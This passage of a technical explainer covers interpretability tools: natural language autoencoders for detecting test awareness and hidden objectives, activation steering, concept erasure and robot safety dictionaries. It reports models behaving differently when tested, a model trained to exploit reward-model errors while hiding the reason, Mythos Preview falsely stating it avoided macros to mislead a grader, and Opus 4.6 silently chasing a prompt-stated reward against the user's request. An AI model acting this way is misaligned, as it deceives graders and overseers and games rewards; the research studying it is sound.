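The reconstructor learns from the difference between its output and h. Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser by giving higher rewards to descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The trained systems explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In some early experiments, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries of the text that led to each activation, and penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from normal language. They also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

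The descriptions often include false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme and claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more often correct. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about what the model expects or intends this way.

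In one case, the researchers tested such a claim by intervening. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", and the description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the word. They changed the description to mention a mouse, computed the difference between the two reconstructions and added it to the activation. With a strong enough change, the second line usually ended in "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time.

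### Awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test, because the model may behave differently in real use. Models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but they may also represent this suspicion without mentioning it. To measure the suspicion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and generated a description for each token. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if another model judged that at least one of its descriptions referred to a test.

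Anthropic's summary of this research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, but in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while programming, they indicated this awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test.

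Since nobody can observe whether a model "believes" it is being tested, the researchers checked whether the measurements changed as they should in three situations:

- Awareness was higher on many tests than in real use. It exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test.
- Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measurement.
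- Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic never raised it and often lowered it, although several of the differences were within the noise.

These checks are good evidence that the measurement follows something related to test awareness, but they do not show that the model was aware in 26% of cases. With 50 descriptions per transcript, an error rate of one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts. The measurement flagged two of 50 internal programming transcripts, and both were about designing evaluations, so the researchers treat 4% as a rough noise level.

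The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method measured a lower rate of awareness than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test. The 50 tokens covered only a small part of each long response, and even descriptions of tokens next to an open mention did not refer to a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare evaluations or conditions.

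The verbaliser is also a language model, so it might recognise a test from other information in the activation even if the original model had not. The researchers think this is less likely than if they asked the model directly, because the verbaliser sees only one activation, not the whole conversation. Even so, a description shows only what can be decoded from an activation, not whether the model used it.

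### Audits and system cards

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions could help uncover a model's hidden objective. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed errors in the system that scores its answers. For example, it had learned from invented documents that such systems give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to its recipes and hid the reason. An AI agent acting as auditor had to find the common cause of this and many other odd behaviours.

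Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12–15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. This is a clear improvement, but most audits still failed. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not their cause. An autoencoder trained on a later layer did not reveal the cause either, so failing to find a hidden motive at one layer would be weak evidence that a model has none.

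Anthropic has used the method to audit new models before release. Some of the findings come from the audit of Opus 4.6, and one appears in the system card (the document describing a model and its safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. In these audits, the researchers mostly used the descriptions to find possible explanations, which they then checked by other means.

For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the answer began, as if the model had misclassified the user as a foreign speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found strong evidence for this in examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

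A deception monitor could raise an understandable alarm but give the wrong reason for the behaviour. In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not before. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive. They traced the influence of sparse features and found that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied more on that result than on the tool's.

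The case in the Mythos Preview system card is harder to verify. The model had to complete a task without macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning. The false line is suspicious in itself, but the claim about the motive depends on the descriptions.

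There is causal evidence for a simpler case in Opus 4.6. When the system prompt indicated a reward for even numbers, the model usually gave an even number even though the user had asked for an odd one, and it never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. The description had therefore identified information the model used. Nobody has shown this for the description of the grader in Mythos Preview.

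## Changing behaviour through concept representations

Someone who knows a concept's direction in a model's activations can strengthen or weaken the concept while the model runs, as well as monitor it. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet this way by clamping single features, and Helff and colleagues used rules to derive conclusions and steered Llama and Gemma towards them.

### Adding and removing a direction

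Let v be the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and let h be the activation at some layer. Adding the concept gives

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the concept. Removing the concept gives

h′ = h − (h·v)v

which is the familiar ablation formula for a vector of length 1. With h = (4, 3) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the reading h·v is 4.8, so removal gives (4, 3) − (2.88, 3.84) = (1.12, −0.84). The product of this vector with v is 0.672 − 0.672 = 0, so it has no component along v.

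Addition shifts every activation by the same amount. With α = −4.8, it has the same effect on (4, 3) as removal, but it changes a reading of 1 to −3.8, which may push the model towards the opposite of the concept. Removal sets every reading to 0, so it leaves activations that already read 0 unchanged. Removal can only switch a concept off, while addition can also introduce one that the input did not contain.

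The designer also has to choose a layer. At an early layer, the model may not have computed the concept yet, and later layers can overwrite the change. At a late layer, few layers remain to turn the concept into different words. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested detection and steering with the same directions at two layers of Gemma 2 9B. Difference-of-means directions detected concepts well at both layers (AUROC 0.96 and 0.92), but their steering score was twice as high at the earlier one. A layer where a probe works well may therefore be a poor place to steer.

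Steering too strongly damages the text, partly because a transformer rescales each activation to a standard size before a layer reads it. Suppose h has length 10 and the added vector is at right angles to it. With α = 5, the original content, which includes the grammar, the topic and the user's question, keeps 10/√(10² + 5²), or 89%, of its size after rescaling. With α = 20 it keeps 45%, and with α = 100 it keeps 10%. For every method that Wu and colleagues tested, the answers followed the instruction less well as steering grew stronger. In the earlier layers, the concept's presence in the answers also rose at first and then fell beyond a certain strength.

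### Recursive feature machines

A classifier and a difference of means both give a direction in one step. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in February 2026) instead uses a recursive feature machine, an algorithm that learns over several rounds which directions matter. To find a direction for fear of marriage, for example, the researchers ask a model about several hundred general statements. Half of the prompts begin by telling the model to play someone who is afraid of marriage. The researchers then take the following steps for each layer.

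1. They train a predictor f to tell from an activation whether the prompt contained the instruction. It compares each new activation with the training examples and relies most on the nearest ones.
2. They compute the gradient of f at each of the n training activations and average the outer products: M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ.
3. They train the predictor again, using M to measure distances so that the influential directions count more, and repeat both steps a few times.
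4. They take the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which the prediction changes most, as the concept vector.

If the gradients at two activations are (2, 0) and (1, 1), the top eigenvector of M is about (0.97, 0.23), which is closer in direction to the larger gradient than their average is. M stays the same if every gradient changes sign, so someone has to choose separately which of the eigenvector's two opposite directions represents the concept.

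UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports work on 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and places. Finding a concept and steering towards it took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor. The method also worked in languages such as Chinese and Hindi. Newer and larger models were easier to steer.

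In one test, Beaglehole and colleagues steered models to translate Python programs into JavaScript, and GPT-4o rated the results. Recursive feature machines did best, while principal components produced no valid translations. The researchers also ran 15 of the top-rated programs. Fourteen passed at least five test cases, and the other did so after the team removed an extra curly bracket. For translation between human languages, the simpler methods did about equally well.

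The researchers find it surprising that this works, because a direction that separates English from Chinese text need not also turn one into the other. They consider the link between detection and steering an open question.

### How details of the extraction change the result

A concept may seem impossible to steer only because its vector was badly chosen. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) repeated the test of 512 concepts on Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt ended with the same four tokens, which announce the assistant's reply, and the researchers varied only which token's activations they used to find the vector. The table shows the share of concepts they could steer.

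| Token used | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header opens | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Header closes | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

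The original study used the token that closes the header. For the last row, Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose, at each layer, the token with the highest attention to the instruction about the concept. They also changed the labels. An instruction to fear snakes affects the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", yet the usual labels mark both prompts as 1. Using the amount of attention as the label raised the success rate above 90%, and the complete method reached about 95%.

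They also compared steering different numbers of layers, using 25 of the concepts. Steering every layer worked best for the 8B model. For a 70B version, steering about 70 layers worked best, and steering half as many worked almost as well.

These vectors come from prompts that assign the model a role, so adding one partly reproduces the effect of an instruction. This raises the question of whether steering does anything that the instruction alone could not.

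### Steering against prompting

Wu and colleagues made that comparison for 500 concepts, which they took from the automatic labels of autoencoder features for Gemma 2. Each model had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether the concept was present (a), whether the answer followed the instruction (b) and whether it was fluent (c). The score is the harmonic mean,

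score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A single 0 makes the score 0, so a model cannot do well by repeating the concept endlessly. For each steering method and concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions and tested the best strength on five other instructions. The table shows averages over two sizes of Gemma 2.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
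|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (finetuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was clearly the best at steering, and its lead was larger in the 9B model than in the 2B one. The probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but its steering score was less than half as high, so a direction can detect a concept well and still steer poorly. As in the earlier example with the directions (1, −1) and (1, 0), a classifier's direction can include a component that only helps detection, and adding that direction to an activation introduces something unrelated to the concept. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, trains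 one vector both to recognise the concept and to make the model more likely to write the example texts.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoders' poor result to the labels, many of which describe single words instead of general ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used examples to select and label the features, and autoencoders then came close to LoRA on the same benchmark. LoRA had scored well below prompting, so this narrows the gap with prompting but does not close it. Relying on labelled examples also gives up some of the autoencoder's original appeal, which was that it needed none. Shone and Dunlap later found that single neurons also matched trained steering methods but not prompting.

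A prompt is therefore the sensible first choice for adding a topic to an answer. Steering is more useful where a prompt is unreliable, for instance because a user can override it with arguments.

### Persona vectors and training

Finetuning can change a model's character as a side effect, which causes some unwanted behaviour. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic extracted persona vectors for traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It produces one group of responses with the trait and one without, and the vector is the difference between the groups' mean activations. Developers can then monitor a model's activations along this vector to see whether the model is drifting, or subtract the vector to suppress a trait that finetuning has introduced.

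Chen and colleagues also used the vectors during finetuning. They added the vector for the unwanted trait while the model trained, and stopped adding it afterwards. Suppose ordinary finetuning on a set of texts would change the weights until the model produced a reading of 3 along the vector for sycophancy. If the researchers add the 3 themselves during training, the weights change less in this direction, and the reading falls back towards 0 once they stop. Chen and colleagues reported that this limited the change in character and preserved general abilities better than subtracting the vector later. The method protects only against what the vector represents, so the model can still learn a related habit that leaves this reading unchanged.

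### Adding several concepts at once

Whether two concepts add up depends first on the angle between them. If v₁ and v₂ have a cosine similarity of c, adding α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ changes the reading along v₁ by

α₁ + cα₂

With both strengths at 2, each reading rises by 3.2 instead of 2 when c = 0.6, and by only 0.8 when c = −0.6. A designer who knows the angle can correct for this. When c = 0.6, lowering both strengths to 1.25 brings the rise back to 2. The total length of the push also affects fluency. Ten vectors at right angles to each other, each with strength 1, add up to a vector of length √10, or about 3.2.

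Correct readings do not guarantee the intended behaviour, because the later layers are nonlinear. Beaglehole and colleagues combined vectors for content with vectors for style, such as Shakespearean English, by adding them at every layer. They point out that earlier researchers had failed to combine vectors within one layer. Their sample texts show that both concepts can appear together, but not how much each weakens the other. Content and style also seem easy to combine, since almost anything can be written in verse. Personality is a harder case, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes work in which researchers extracted ten persona vectors, one for each end of the five traits in a standard personality model, and found that they could combine them by addition and subtraction. AxBench tested concepts one at a time, so its scores do not measure interference between them.

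### What linear erasure guarantees

Steering works only while the intervention is applied, and a representation that reads 0 along one direction can still encode the concept. Linear concept erasure sets a stricter standard, under which no linear classifier trained on the changed representations should predict the concept with a lower average loss than a constant guess.

Activations meet this standard if their mean is the same with and without the concept. Let s = w·h + b be the score of any linear classifier. Equal means imply that the average score s̄ is the same in both groups. The usual loss functions L are convex, so the average loss in a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. If p₊ and p₋ are the shares of the two groups, then

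average loss ≥ p₊ L(s̄, present) + p₋ L(s̄, absent)

The right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that gives every input the same score s̄, so the linear classifier cannot have a lower loss than the best constant classifier.

Removing the difference-of-means direction makes the means equal, but removing a classifier's direction usually does not. In the example where the concept adds (1, 0), removing the classifier's direction (1, −1) leaves a difference of (0.5, 0.5), which a new classifier can find. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) equalises the means while changing the activations as little as possible on average.

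The guarantee has three gaps. First, a nonlinear classifier may still detect the concept. If an entry is 1 or −1 equally often when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, the means are equal, but squaring the entry reveals the concept. The model's later layers are nonlinear and could do the same. Second, the guarantee covers a linear classifier's loss but not its accuracy. If the entry is instead −1 in 90% of cases with the concept and 9 in the other 10%, its mean is still 0, yet a cut-off at −0.5 has a balanced accuracy of 95%. Third, the means have to be equal on the texts the model processes in use, which may differ from those used to compute the erasure.

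Concepts can also interfere with each other when their directions are removed one at a time. Removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (4, 3) leaves (0, 3). Removing (0.6, 0.8) from that gives (−1.44, 1.08), which again has a component along the first direction, −1.44. Erasing both concepts requires removing the whole plane that the two directions span, along with anything else stored in it.

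### Removing a concept from the weights

Anyone who runs the model can leave out a change to its activations, but a change to the weights stays in place. PISCES, a 2025 method that Barez and colleagues include among the safety applications of interpretability, edits the vectors that MLP neurons add to the residual stream. It rewrites each neuron's output vector w as a sum of dictionary features, identifies the set C of features that belong to the unwanted concept, and takes them out:

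w′ = w − Σ_{i∈C} fᵢdᵢ

The edit leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, so the neuron can still serve its other functions. The edit can only be as complete as the set C. If the dictionary has split the concept into eleven features and the search finds nine, the other two remain in the weights. Shone and Dunlap's findings on unlearning are a reason to test such an edit with more than one kind of question.

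Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, avoid the search by deciding before training where the concept will be. They trained small autoencoders to reproduce colours, with four or five numbers in the middle layer, and reserved the first of these for red. Only about 83 of 96,064 training examples carried the label "red". The loss has three parts besides the reconstruction error, where z is the middle layer's activation, scaled to length 1, and v is the reserved direction:

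- An anchor term, 1 − z·v, pulls the labelled examples towards v.
- A separation term averages (zᵢ·zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of examples, which keeps them from crowding together. The high power means that a pair with a similarity of 0.99 contributes 0.37, while a pair with 0.9 contributes almost nothing.
- An optional repulsion term, such as max(0, z·v), pushes all examples away from v, so that only the labelled concept has a reason to stay there.

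The researchers then removed red in two ways. Suppression removes the component along v while the network runs, and weight ablation permanently sets the weights of the reserved dimension to zero. The table shows the resulting increase in mean squared error.

| Colour | No repulsion: suppression | No repulsion: weight ablation | With repulsion: suppression | With repulsion: weight ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
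| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The expected error for red would be 0.25 if the network answered "middle grey" and 0.33 if it answered with a random colour, so red had effectively gone. Without repulsion, weight ablation also destroyed cyan, the opposite of red, which the network had apparently stored at the negative end of the same dimension. With repulsion, cyan moved elsewhere and survived. The printed formula for suppression would remove the negative end too, so the researchers presumably applied it only to positive readings.

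These results come from the most selective of 60 training runs for each design, on a task with three input numbers. Knowledge useful for a cyberattack is less clearly defined than a colour, and much of it overlaps with ordinary programming. The cyan result is still a useful warning for larger models, because it shows that pulling a concept to a known place does not keep other concepts out of that place.

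### Damping unsafe concepts in robots

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, so a harmful instruction can lead the robot to start a fire. In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a dictionary of named concepts for such models. They used one model to list the objects in the training images and instructions, such as "bowl", "knife" and "gasoline", and another to write about 40 robot instructions for each concept and give the concept a harmfulness weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The concept's direction uᵢ is the first principal component of the robot model's activations on these instructions.

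While the robot runs, the system approximates each activation h as a sparse sum of these directions with coefficients zᵢ, and computes the risk

s = Σᵢ wᵢ|zᵢ|

If s exceeds 0.85, it shrinks the eight riskiest concepts, the set K, by 60%:

h′ = h − 0.6 Σ_{i∈K} zᵢuᵢ

Suppose "gasoline" has a weight of 0.9 and a coefficient of 0.8, and "flame" has a weight of 0.5 and a coefficient of −0.6. The risk is 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02, so the coefficients shrink to 0.32 and −0.24. The risk calculation uses the absolute value of each coefficient because a principal component has no natural sign. The robot keeps moving because only part of the activation changes.

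The table shows how often two robot models carried out harmful instructions and how often they completed harmless tasks. The safety prompt told the model to check for danger and refuse if necessary.

| Model and measure | No defence | Safety prompt | SAFE-Dict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, harmful instructions | 84.7% | 41.2% | 7.8% |
| OpenVLA, harmless tasks | 78.6% | 67.4% | 75.8% |
| π0.5, harmful instructions | 86.3% | 44.5% | 9.1% |
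| π0.5, harmless tasks | 79.4% | 69.2% | 76.9% |

Steering worked better than prompting here, the reverse of the result in AxBench, probably because these models learned to turn short commands into movements and had little training in following a general instruction to refuse. The method also helped when attackers disguised the harmful instruction, cutting their success rate with Llama 3.2 Vision from 74% to 6%. A dictionary built for one set of tasks transferred only partly to another, where it reduced harmful actions from 73% to 28%. A dictionary built for the second set reduced them to 11%.

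On a test with longer household tasks, task completion fell from 66.5% to 59.2%, while "safe success" rose from 27.3% to 72.5%. The paper defines safe success as completing the task and meeting every safety condition. A rate defined that way could not exceed the completion rate, so the figures are probably shares of completed tasks. In that case, the robot safely completed about 43% of all tasks, up from about 18%.

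The risk score adds up concepts without recording how they are related. One of the sentences Wen and colleagues used for "gasoline" is an instruction for the robot to move the can away from a heater for safety. It contains much the same concepts as an instruction to put the can on the heater, so the system might damp both. This is another instance of the binding problem. Many of the hazards in the paper's test arise only when harmless objects are combined.

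Wen and colleagues support the method with two theorems, both of which rest on strong assumptions. Under the first theorem, the angle between the estimated and true directions of a concept shrinks in proportion to √(log d / n) for n sentences and d dimensions. This assumes that the sentences for a concept activate that concept and otherwise add only noise without a dominant direction. But real sentences about bowls also differ in their verbs, rooms and people, and these differences may account for the largest variation. In AxBench, the first principal component of a concept's positive examples was one of the weakest steering directions, with a score of 0.105. However, Wen and colleagues report that suppressing a single hazard concept mainly affected tasks involving that hazard, which suggests that their directions represented the intended concepts.

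The other theorem limits the error on new inputs:

error ≤ ideal error + L × concept error + O(√(M/n))

Here M is the number of concepts, n is the number of samples and L limits how quickly safety can change as the concepts change. The theorem assumes that the concepts contain everything that determines whether an action is safe. A list of concepts without their relations fails this assumption whenever the danger depends on how objects are arranged. A yes-or-no safety verdict also jumps at the boundary between safe and unsafe, so no finite L holds there. The theorems explain why the method could work, but they don't certify that a robot is safe. Wen and colleagues note that the dictionary cannot cover hazards nobody anticipated, and that the method does not address faulty perception or unstable movements.

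### Side effects and reversals

Changing an activation along one concept's direction also changes its readings for overlapping concepts. If "weapon" and "kitchen knife" have a cosine similarity of 0.3 and an activation's reading for "weapon" is 5, removing "weapon" lowers the reading for "kitchen knife" by 1.5. Testing only whether the unwanted behaviour has stopped would miss this side effect, so evaluations should include harmless tasks close to the forbidden ones.

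Steering can also have the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs. Suppose a later layer multiplies the concept's reading by a quantity that is positive in most texts and negative in a few. Raising the reading then raises the output for most texts and lowers it for the others. TCAV scores between 0 and 1 reflect the same kind of difference between images. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found such reversals in language models, affecting a large share of the inputs for some behaviours. An average improvement can therefore hide cases that became worse, so a safety test should report the share of inputs that moved in the wrong direction.

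The same operations can weaken a model's safeguards as well as strengthen them, so access to a model's activations is itself a security question.

Large models may also resist steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026) report that Llama 3.3 70B can correct itself when steering pushes an answer off topic, and they link this to features that respond to off-topic text. Such resistance would help against an attacker's steering but hinder a safety system that relies on steering. The researchers tested only harmless cases, such as pushing the answer to a maths question towards body positions, and had features for only one layer. The results do not show whether the same mechanism would resist steering towards harmful content, or whether an attacker could avoid it.
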